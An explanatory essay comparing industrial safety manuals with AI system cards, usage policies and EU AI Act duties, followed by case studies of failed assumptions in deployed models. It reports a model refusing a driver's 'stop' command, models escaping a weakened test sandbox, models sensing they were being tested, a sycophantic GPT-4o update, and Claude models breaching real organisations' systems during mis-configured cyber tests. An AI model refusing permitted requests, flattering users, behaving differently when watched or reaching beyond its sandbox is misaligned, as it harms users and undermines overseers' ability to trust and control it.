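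Suppliers rarely operate the systems they supply. The Eclipse Foundation's project has no cars of its own, so it uses each of its safety manuals to ask car makers and distributors to report bugs they find in the field. Without these reports, the supplier may never learn that an assumption has failed, and can't warn its other customers.

### A motor for every layout

John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, doubt that it is practical to analyse a part separately from its use. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), they describe a flat electric motor for cars, on which one of them had advised. A car might have one motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. Other designs drive only the rear wheels, with either one motor on the axle or one at each wheel. The researchers found that covering these arrangements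 was more complex than analysing an actual design.

If a car's only motor is on the rear axle and cuts out, the car loses drive evenly, but if a motor at one wheel cuts out, the car may pull to one side. The same motor failure therefore has different consequences depending on the layout, so the supplier has to work through every layout, including ones that no customer will ever build.

The paper describes one experience, without figures for the effort, and does not show that safety elements out of context fail in general. Carmakers use many such microcontrollers and software components, which offer roughly the same service in every car. The difficulty grows when the effect of a failure depends heavily on what surrounds the part. A supplier can reduce this difficulty by approving only a few layouts and listing them in the manual, as IEC 61508 suppliers do for configurable equipment. The supplier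 then sells to fewer customers, or some customers have to do the analysis themselves.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A supplier can list only the assumptions its engineers have noticed. To find more assumptions, ZVEI recommends checking a program's signals against guide words such as "too high", "too late", "too often" and "out of sequence". These words would have led engineers to useful questions before several of the accidents. "Too high" applies to the horizontal bias on Ariane 5, "too often" to the repeated commands of MCAS, and "out of sequence" to the operator's edits on the Therac-25.

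None of ZVEI's guide words naturally leads an analyst to ask whether two places can have the same name, which someone needed to ask about the British flight-plan software. ZVEI leaves the experts doing the analysis to judge whether they have thought of everything.

### Manuals that nobody reads

Customers often prefer a certificate of one or two pages to a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *Hymn sheet* describes buyers who were "surprisingly happy with a certificate" and left without the information essential for the design. IEC 61508 does not require certificates, and anyone can issue one. A certificate may cover only some clauses of the standard, and its figures may be for the most favourable configuration. A component with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with the standard.

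In the car industry, ZVEI warns that companies easily overlook the work of integrating a safety element out of context. They buy the element to save effort, so they don't welcome a manual full of tasks. A longer manual does not solve this. On Ariane, the explanation for leaving the BH variable unprotected was lost in a mass of documents.

Computers can check some conditions without relying on anyone to read the manual, as CrowdStrike's now do with the number of fields. ZVEI describes a similar technique for cars, in which the tool that assembles the software reports an error if ordinary code calls a safety function it has no permission to use. A valve's yearly test and the presence of a second controller on a night shift are harder to automate, so someone must be responsible for them.

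Manuals do not always make clear who is responsible for meeting a condition of safe use. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* lists what suppliers must tell users of devices that exchange safety data over industrial networks. It assigns responsibility for implementing one time limit and reacting to errors to the vendor, the integrator or both. Leveson warns that when two parties share a task, each may assume that the other is doing it. She advises companies to make somebody responsible for every check, and sometimes to choose an independent group, because project managers face schedule pressure.

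## Model cards and usage policies compared with safety manuals

A company that builds a general-purpose model into its product gets a *model card* or *system card* instead of a safety manual. The card is the developer's published account of the model's intended uses, limits, test results and safeguards. The company must also accept a *usage policy*, the developer's rules on what customers may do with the model. European Union law requires developers to give integrators some further information. Unlike a safety manual, the AI documents mostly omit the conditions under which each claim holds.

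### Model cards for single tasks

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record that developers publish with a trained model. They were responding to failures discovered only after companies had started using the models. Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The models' documentation, if there was any, gave customers little warning.

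The idea for model cards came partly from electronics, where suppliers publish datasheets on how a component performs under different test conditions. A model card has nine sections, which cover the model's version, intended uses, test data and test results, among other things. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break the results down by group of people and by circumstances of use. An integrator who knows what share of her users' inputs falls into each class can multiply that share by the card's failure rate for the class, then add the products to estimate the overall failure rate, as with an operational profile.

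In the "out-of-scope uses" section of a model card, the developer warns customers against unsuitable uses. Mitchell and colleagues modeled this section on the warning labels on food and toys and the disclaimers in datasheets. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", a token being a word or part of one. This is a boundary assumption that an integrator can enforce with a line of code. The example omits how much worse the model performs below 100 tokens, so the integrator could not work out the consequences of breaking the condition.

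"Model Cards for Model Reporting" let developers define a model's intended use as broadly or as narrowly as they liked. That is harmless for the two models in its sample cards, which detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments in text. But nobody can list all the classes of input for a model that writes programs, answers medical questions and plans holidays. If its card gives failure rates for only a few classes, the integrator has to guess the rates for the others.

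### System cards for general-purpose models

Developers of large models now publish much longer documents and usually call them system cards, because they cover the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a recent example. Its executive summary describes the model as an upgrade with gains in coding, mathematics, science and long professional tasks. Most of the tests it then summarises examine whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems or run a covert influence campaign, whether it could speed up AI research, and how it responds to requests that touch on the usage policy. Anthropic reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. In long conversations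 it did better than its predecessor on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

These results matter to the public and to any integrator worried about malicious users. They are less useful to a company that wants to summarise insurance claims and needs to know how often the summaries will give the wrong amount. Many of the findings are also comparisons, such as "slightly lower than Claude Opus 5". These help an integrator already using Opus 5 decide what to test again before switching, but a new customer has no baseline to compare with.

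Anthropic tested the model as an agent, acting on a computer by itself, without the additional safeguards applied in production, so the results describe a configuration that ordinary customers do not get. This is a cautious choice, since the safeguards should only make the model less likely to help with malicious requests. But safeguards can also stop a product from doing its job, and tests without them cannot measure how often that happens.

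Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model in two configurations. Fable is on general sale and has *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and block risky ones in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted customers. Anthropic reports running its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, though most integrators would be using Fable 5.1. It warns integrators that the classifiers "will continue to block some benign or borderline uses". This is close to an assumption of use, because it means that an integrator's product in biology or security must cope with refusals.

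The warning doesn't include a rate. Anthropic released the next versions on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If the old version blocked one request in 10 from a particular product, the new one would block about one in 22. If the old version blocked one in 100, the new one would block about one in 220. An integrator can't tell from the percentage alone which of these is closer to her case.

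### A product that runs on two models

When Fable blocks a request, the customer still gets an answer, but from an older model. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 the biology ones. Suppose the classifiers block a share b of a product's requests. If Fable fails on a fraction f₁ of the requests it answers, and the older model on a fraction f₂ of the blocked ones, the product's failure rate is

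P = (1 − b) f₁ + b f₂.

For an invented biology laboratory product with b = 20 per cent, f₁ = 1 per cent and f₂ = 5 per cent, P = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018, nearly twice the rate for Fable alone. Biology blocks fell by about 40 per cent with Fable 5.2. The same reduction in this example would lower b to 12 per cent and P to about 0.015 if neither model changed.

An integrator who tests the finished product with realistic requests will measure the mixture, so she can get the right figure for today without knowing about the arrangement. But the figure will change whenever the developer adjusts the classifiers, which can happen between model releases. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic calls the wide safety margin of its cybersecurity classifiers temporary and plans to reduce false alarms.

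### What the test results are evidence of

System cards do contain some quantified failure rates. Anthropic placed several models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computer environment, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox 39 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. These figures show clear progress under one set of conditions. An integrator whose sandbox is sound and whose tasks can be solved without escaping should see far fewer escapes, but she can't calculate how many from the 3.1 per cent figure.

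Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Their test results may therefore depend partly on the test setting itself. Engineers who test a valve have to reproduce the plant's pressure and temperature, but they don't have to worry that the valve will respond to signs of being on a test bench. Anthropic says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and research into the models' inner workings.

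In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi, who has reviewed many of these cards, complains that judgments about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are ultimately "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data but does not make clear which result would have led to a different conclusion, though he thinks most of the decisions are good. A safety case for an industrial part would have to state the limit before testing, as SIL grades do by setting maximum failure rates.

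He also points out that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is a safe way to check whether the released model is too capable, but it gives an overestimate to an integrator who wants to know whether the model is capable enough.

### Usage policies and human review

A usage policy mainly lists prohibited uses, such as making weapons, committing fraud or spying on people. It may also set conditions on permitted uses, the most important of which for safety is human review.

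Under Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025, a qualified professional must review a model's advice or recommendations before they directly affect consumers in fields including law, health care, insurance and finance. The business using the model must also tell its customers that it is using AI. These requirements apply to consumer products but not to sales between businesses. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as medicine, credit and employment, without human review.

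If a customer breaches the usage policy, the developer can restrict or close its account. This helps enforce the policy, but it protects the public and the developer more than the integrator. It can also create a hazard, because a product that relies on the model for something important suddenly loses access to it, so the integrator needs a fallback.

### What EU law requires developers to hand over

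The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to give integrators, which the Act calls "downstream providers", enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and to keep that information up to date (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The law also protects trade secrets, so developers can hold some details back.

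The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of AI system it can go into, the usage policy, the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, the tools an integrator needs, and information about the training data. It does not list failure rates or test results. Developers must document how they tested the model and what they found, but under Article 53 that documentation goes to regulators on request.

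Independent experts drafted the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it commit to answering an integrator's request for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. They also commit to keeping old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model went on the market.

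The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the code, marks each entry for the AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI), for national authorities or for integrators. Two entries cover assumptions, one about the design of the model and one about its training, and neither goes to integrators. It is hard to say how much integrators lose as a result. The recommended length for the design entry is 100 words, and a developer would probably fill it with technical choices rather than conditions of safe use. But on Ariane, too, information about a component's limits stayed with people who did not know how others would use it.

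Integrators receive an entry on intended uses, with a recommended length of 200 words, and one of up to 300 words on the kinds of system the model can go into. The developer may instead list restricted uses and the systems the model should not go into, but this leaves every other use open, whether or not anybody has tested it. AUTOSAR's list of assumed uses did little to rule uses out, and a list of intended uses for a general-purpose model is likely to have the same weakness.

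The most useful provision for an integrator is the right to request more information. She could ask how often the model refuses requests like hers, or whether the developer changes the safeguards between releases. But the developer may cite trade secrets, or may never have measured what she asks about. Article 53 also exempts most models released under free and open-source licences with public parameters, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risks. An integrator who uses an exempt model is in much the same position as a medical device manufacturer using software of unknown provenance.

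### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, though signing does not prove that a company complies. Meta is not on the list. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the documentation duties.

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August, while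 Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One was about the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither set seems to have focused on what integrators are told. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how integrators can complain to the Commission if they think a developer has broken the rules. They have to identify themselves and give enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. Some may hesitate to do this when they depend on the supplier.

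Integrators will need the information most when their own duties begin. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the heaviest requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### The documents side by side

| | Safety manual | System card | Usage policy | EU form, integrator's part |
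|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated function | Named safety functions | Broad areas of ability | None | Intended or restricted uses |
| Failure rates | Per hour or per demand | Scores and rates on the developer's own tests | None | No entry |
| Conditions of use | Configurations, surroundings, test intervals | Some warnings, such as blocked requests | Prohibited uses and rules for sensitive fields | Suitable or unsuitable systems; required hardware and software |
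| Duties on the integrator | Meet every assumption of use or justify the departure | Few | Obey the rules; arrange human review in some fields | None beyond the usage policy, which it links to |
| Evidence | Supplier must have it and make it available | Test results, some from outside testers | Not applicable | Test results go to regulators on request |
| Version covered | One part in listed configurations | One model, sometimes with two sets of safeguards | All the developer's models | Versions named in the form |
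| Notice of changes | A changed part needs a revised manual | New card with a new model | New policy with a starting date | Developer updates the form and keeps old versions |
| If a condition is breached | The claim lapses until the integrator restores it | Not specified | Developer can restrict or end access | Developer, not integrator, faces fines for breaking the Act |

The AI documents are perhaps weakest in the row on notice of changes. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI let business customers keep using a fixed, dated version of a model, and Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring one. This gives an integrator time to test a replacement. However, the classifiers around a fixed model may still change, which may alter how a product behaves without altering anything in the EU form.

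### A rule about conduct and an assumption about the world

A usage policy and an assumption of use differ even when they require the same thing. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft letters telling patients how to take their medicines, and one draft in 100 contains a wrong dose. The usage policy requires a qualified person to review each letter, and the hospital has a pharmacist do it.

A safety manual for the same model would contain a claim and a condition. The claim might be that at most one letter in 1,000 reaches a patient with a wrong dose. The assumption of use would be that a qualified person compares every dose with the prescription and catches at least nine out of ten wrong ones, since

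0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001.

Now suppose the pharmacist has 200 letters a day, most of them correct, and begins to skim. If she catches only half of the wrong doses, the rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one letter in 200. The hospital still obeys the usage policy, because a professional reviews every letter, but the claim in the safety manual is now false. The hospital can detect this by slipping letters with deliberate errors into her pile and counting how many she catches.

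Conversely, if the hospital doesn't tell patients that it uses AI, it breaks the policy, but the number of wrong doses stays the same. Because a rule can be broken without a claim failing, and vice versa, an integrator who watches for one may miss the other.

Like the assumption about the pharmacist, Boeing's assumption about pilots concerned a person who has to notice and correct a machine's mistake. Boeing's was false, but it specified a time, four seconds, that other people could later compare with studies of real pilots, which isn't possible with a requirement for "human review".

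A usage policy is better suited than a safety manual to preventing deliberate misuse. A tool for stalking people might work exactly as its builder intended, so an assumption of use would not stop a customer from building it, though a rule with a penalty might. The policy becomes a problem only if an integrator treats compliance with it as evidence that her product is safe.

### The case against a safety manual for a model

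Developers have serious reasons not to write a full safety manual. Such a manual starts with the component's safety function, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. McDermid, Jia and Habli found it hard to analyse one electric motor for a handful of car layouts. A model developer would have to analyse its model for thousands of products, most of which do not exist yet.

A failure rate would also depend on what customers ask the model, so any single figure would be wrong for most of them. A wrong figure can be worse than none, as AECL's claim about the safety of its improved Therac-25 was for the staff at Yakima.

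Unlike the maker of a valve, a model developer has to consider that a precise account of which requests get past the safeguards against weapons or hacking would be useful to attackers. Models also change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within ten weeks, so a manual as thorough as those for industrial parts could soon be out of date.

The first two reasons count against a manual for everything the model can do, but not against one for a few uses. Like a supplier of configurable equipment, a developer could choose a task, such as extracting the total and due date from English-language invoices. It could then publish the error rate for a named version of the model, the kinds of invoice it tested and the scan quality it assumed. Uses outside the manual would continue as they do now. Such a narrow claim would resemble the 2018 model card more than today's system cards.

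The argument about attackers holds for safeguards against misuse, but not for arithmetic mistakes, slow answers or refusals of harmless requests, which are the failures an honest integrator has to design for. Rapid change means manuals take more work, but it also makes the missing information more valuable, because each release can invalidate an integrator's earlier tests.

As of late 2026, no major developer seems to have published a safety manual for a general-purpose model. Developers may judge that too few customers want one to cover the cost of producing it.

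### Attempts from the safety engineers' side

Standards bodies have asked what it would take to use AI in a safety function. ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, in 2024, and a joint group has since been working on a specification, TS 22440, to follow it. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing safety standards. The second requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For the third, no known set of methods is sufficient. A large language model that carries out a safety function by itself seems to belong in the third class, at least for now. TR 5469 also covers designs in which engineers separate the AI from the safety function so that the AI has no influence on it, which is close to what an interlock does.

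ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and AI in road vehicles. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tried to apply it to a language model from outside the car industry. Under the standard, an AI system's behaviour should match human values and the intent behind the system. One suggested measure is to reward the model for the right behaviour during training, which is expensive and which generally only the developer can do. Another is to specify the values, which in practice usually means instructing the model in plain text. Feakins and colleagues cite a description of such guardrails as a fox guarding the henhouse. Unlike an interlock, an instruction works only if the model follows it.

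To see what evidence an integrator could gather herself, they used Talk2Drive, a published system that lets a driver control a car by voice. One program transcribes the driver's speech, and a language model turns the text into a command that moves the car. They tried four models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, on 30 spoken commands for motorways, intersections and parking.

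Some answers came in less than a tenth of a second, but some models that do better on other tasks took many seconds. A car travelling at 108 kilometres per hour covers 90 metres in three seconds. The models also made consistent errors in the commands they wrote, and one refused when the driver told it to stop.

Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that the failures exist, and 30 commands are too few to estimate how often they occur. They also lay out a safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering, and mark where evidence is missing. For example, it is unclear how a monitor could detect a bad command in time. An earlier paper, *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025), warned that the way developers build these models can be too complex for established safety methods, which engineers designed for a known context.

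The refusal to stop shows that a developer could write some assumptions of use without measuring anything. A developer knows that its model may refuse any request, that an answer may take many seconds, and that a blocked request may go to another model. It could publish these as conditions on the integrator's product, which must reach a safe state without an answer from the model, set its own time limit, and not rely on two answers coming from the same model. To meet the first condition, a car maker would have to keep the brake pedal independent of the language model, and could check this on a drawing.

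## Assumptions that failed when AI models were put to use

Experiments and incidents since 2024 suggest what the conditions missing from AI documents need to cover. In each of the five cases below, people relied on an assumption that proved false: that patients describe their symptoms fully, that conversations are short, that a model stays the same from one week to the next, that an answer arrives in time, or that a test computer has no internet connection.

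### Patients who leave things out

A model with medical knowledge can help a patient only if the patient mentions the right symptoms and picks the right advice out of the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, using a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

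The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios. Three groups consulted a language model, and a control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
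| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when given the whole case, but in only 69 per cent of conversations with participants. In about half of those successful conversations, the participant's answer did not include a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of the people with models. The two groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action, which the models did not do especially well even alone.

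Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, although the full scenario was available to read, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

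The usual tests did not predict any of this. On 236 exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80 per cent where the participants using them scored below 20. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, far more often than the real ones. Their choices also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten or none of them chose the right course of action. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were not the ones that were hard for people. A line fitted through the results would have had a slope near 1 if the two had matched, but for naming conditions the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. Boeing's tests of its assumed pilot response had a similar weakness, because the task in the simulator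 was easier than the one pilots faced in flight.

A written condition of use might have read: "The model names a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases if it receives a complete written description of the case." An integrator could not ensure that the general public gave complete descriptions, but she could see at once that the 95 per cent did not apply to her product. She could then have the product ask about missing symptoms, or have a nurse collect them, and test the result with real patients.

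The models in the study date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users will benefit. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with clinicians in interviews with simulated psychiatric patients. The best models were rated higher than human experts on expressed empathy, the rigour of their diagnoses and the suitability of their treatments. The experts were still better interviewers, working more efficiently and with a clearer goal (4.25 against 3.72). Interviewing is the skill that patients who leave things out most need from a medical chatbot. But these patients were simulated too, so the caution about Bean's simulated patients also applies here.

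A patient may also leave out facts that make ordinary advice dangerous. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fourth model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a profile written by a professional in the field. Without a profile, answers averaged about 5 (safe). With one, the same answers averaged about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users. For example, when someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, eating a little less is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

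Kempermann and colleagues then added personal details to the questions, using either details that users said they would disclose or details that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither closed the gap completely. The exact scores mean little, because the judge was a model that the researchers had not checked against human experts. But the drop for vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both subjects. An integrator with many vulnerable users can't rely on a safety score for an average user.

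### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) in response to cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that went against its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI did not say how often this happened, or whether it had played a part in any of those cases.

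The assumption that a conversation is short resembles the Patriot designers' assumption about running time. However, the Patriot's clock error grew at a calculable rate, while OpenAI gave no number of messages after which its safeguards become unreliable.

Longer conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards did not weaken. If each reply has a probability p of being unsafe, and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in n is

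1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each reply has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failure, an invented figure. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 per cent after 10 replies and 18 per cent after 200. If the chance per reply rises during the conversation, as OpenAI's statement implies, the second figure is too low. A test that uses single messages can only measure the chance of failure at the beginning.

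OpenAI has since claimed that an updated GPT-5 is over 95 per cent reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes and reports tests of them on long conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in cases where the user might harm others.

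OpenAI does not give the rates it started from, but no rate can exceed 100 per cent. If the rate of safe responses rose by half, it was therefore at most 67 per cent before the change. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it was at most 50 per cent. These limits don't necessarily contradict the earlier claim of 95 per cent, because the company designed the later tests to be difficult. But an integrator can't tell which figure is closer to what her own users would experience.

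A useful condition of use would specify a conversation length. For example, it could say that the developer has tested the safeguards in conversations of up to 100 messages, and that a product must add its own checks beyond that. This would be easy to enforce because a program can count messages. OpenAI's figures don't provide such a limit, because none of them shows how the rate of safe answers changes with conversation length.

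Starting a new conversation to fix this has a drawback that restarting a Patriot did not, because the model loses any warning signs from the old one. A user may mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and ask a seemingly harmless question in the next. OpenAI now has a separate model write short "safety summaries" of such signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI describes this as a feature of ChatGPT, so a company that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model should not assume the chatbot will have it.

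OpenAI made its original statement when GPT-5 was new and many of its users' earlier conversations had been with GPT-4o. OpenAI's later figures suggest that current models do considerably better, but those figures come from the company's own tests.

### An update that nobody had chosen

People who use a product repeatedly expect it to behave as it did last time. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by the next day the new version had reached all users. It was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern, partly because so many people asked ChatGPT for personal advice. The company did not report any specific injuries.

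The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial when its engineers tested them separately. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the company thinks the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

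OpenAI released the update after its automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But flattery wins approval, so a trial that measures approval will count flattery as a success. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model discourage it.

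Users could not have tested for it either, because OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, expecting it to be subtle. It was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name.

OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the update reached other companies' products. An integrator who had built on a dated version of the model would have been able to choose when to switch versions, unlike one who used whatever version was current or whose staff worked in ChatGPT.

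The safety manual would state a condition such as "Test results apply only to the named version; repeat your tests after every change." This would have helped little in April 2025 unless OpenAI had also committed to announcing changes. An integrator can partly protect herself by asking the model the same questions every night and comparing the answers. That would have caught the April update only if some of her questions invited flattery, and OpenAI's engineers had not thought to include such questions in their own release tests.

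OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, to add tests for sycophancy, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. It has since reported that GPT-5 is less sycophantic. This fault is therefore weak evidence about current models, but products that always use a developer's latest version still change whenever the developer updates it.

### Commands that came late, or not at all

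A driver who tells a car to stop needs a correct response within a second or two. Feakins and colleagues tested four models on 30 spoken driving commands, using a laptop rather than a real car. The models failed in quite different ways.

| Model | Mean delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) | Distance covered in the longest delay at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 138 m |
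| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 136 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 157 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 (without speech recognition) | 105.1 | 3.2 km |

The delays, except for Gemini's mean, include the time a separate program took to transcribe the driver's speech. Gemini 3 Flash is a *reasoning model*, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. This often improves the answer but takes time. The researchers also tried the larger Gemini 3 Pro but gave up on it because it was too slow.

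Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the four models, refused to stop. When the driver said "Stop here please", it replied that it could not assist with the request. The other three stopped, but this is only slightly reassuring about newer models. By the formula for failure-free service, 30 commands without a refusal rule out only refusal rates above about one in ten, at 95 per cent confidence.

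The transcription program also made errors. In Claude's run it returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model responded with a command to change to the left lane. In GPT-5.2's run it turned an English sentence about leaving a car park into Welsh, though the model still chose the right command. Feakins and colleagues compared all the commands with those of a simple keyword rule, and the models matched it in 57 to 70 per cent of cases. The rule is too crude for these figures to measure accuracy. It responded to "Please speed up" on the motorway with a lane change to the left.

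Putting a language model between a driver and a car assumes that the model receives what the driver said, responds to it, and does so in time. A safety manual could require a program that checks all three by rejecting empty transcriptions, treating refusals as failed commands and setting a time limit. With a five-second limit, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 would have answered all 30 commands in time, Claude would have been late on at least one, and Gemini on several. A car at motorway speed covers 150 metres in five seconds, so that limit would be acceptable for choosing a parking space but not for avoiding a collision. The checks also wouldn't catch a well-formed command that arrives on time but moves the car into the wrong lane.

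The test used models that companies have since replaced. Delays depend on the model, its settings and the developer's servers, so the figures in the table are probably out of date. An integrator could measure new ones in an afternoon. The conflict between careful reasoning and quick answers is likely to persist, because the models that do best on difficult tasks often take more steps.

### A test environment connected to the internet

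Developers test whether their AI models can break into computers by giving them exercises in environments that are meant to be closed. The model has to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated company's machines. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that some of these environments had not been closed.

Anthropic's instructions stated that the test environments were simulations without internet access. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet without either company knowing. As a result, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. At one, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another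 incident, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers.

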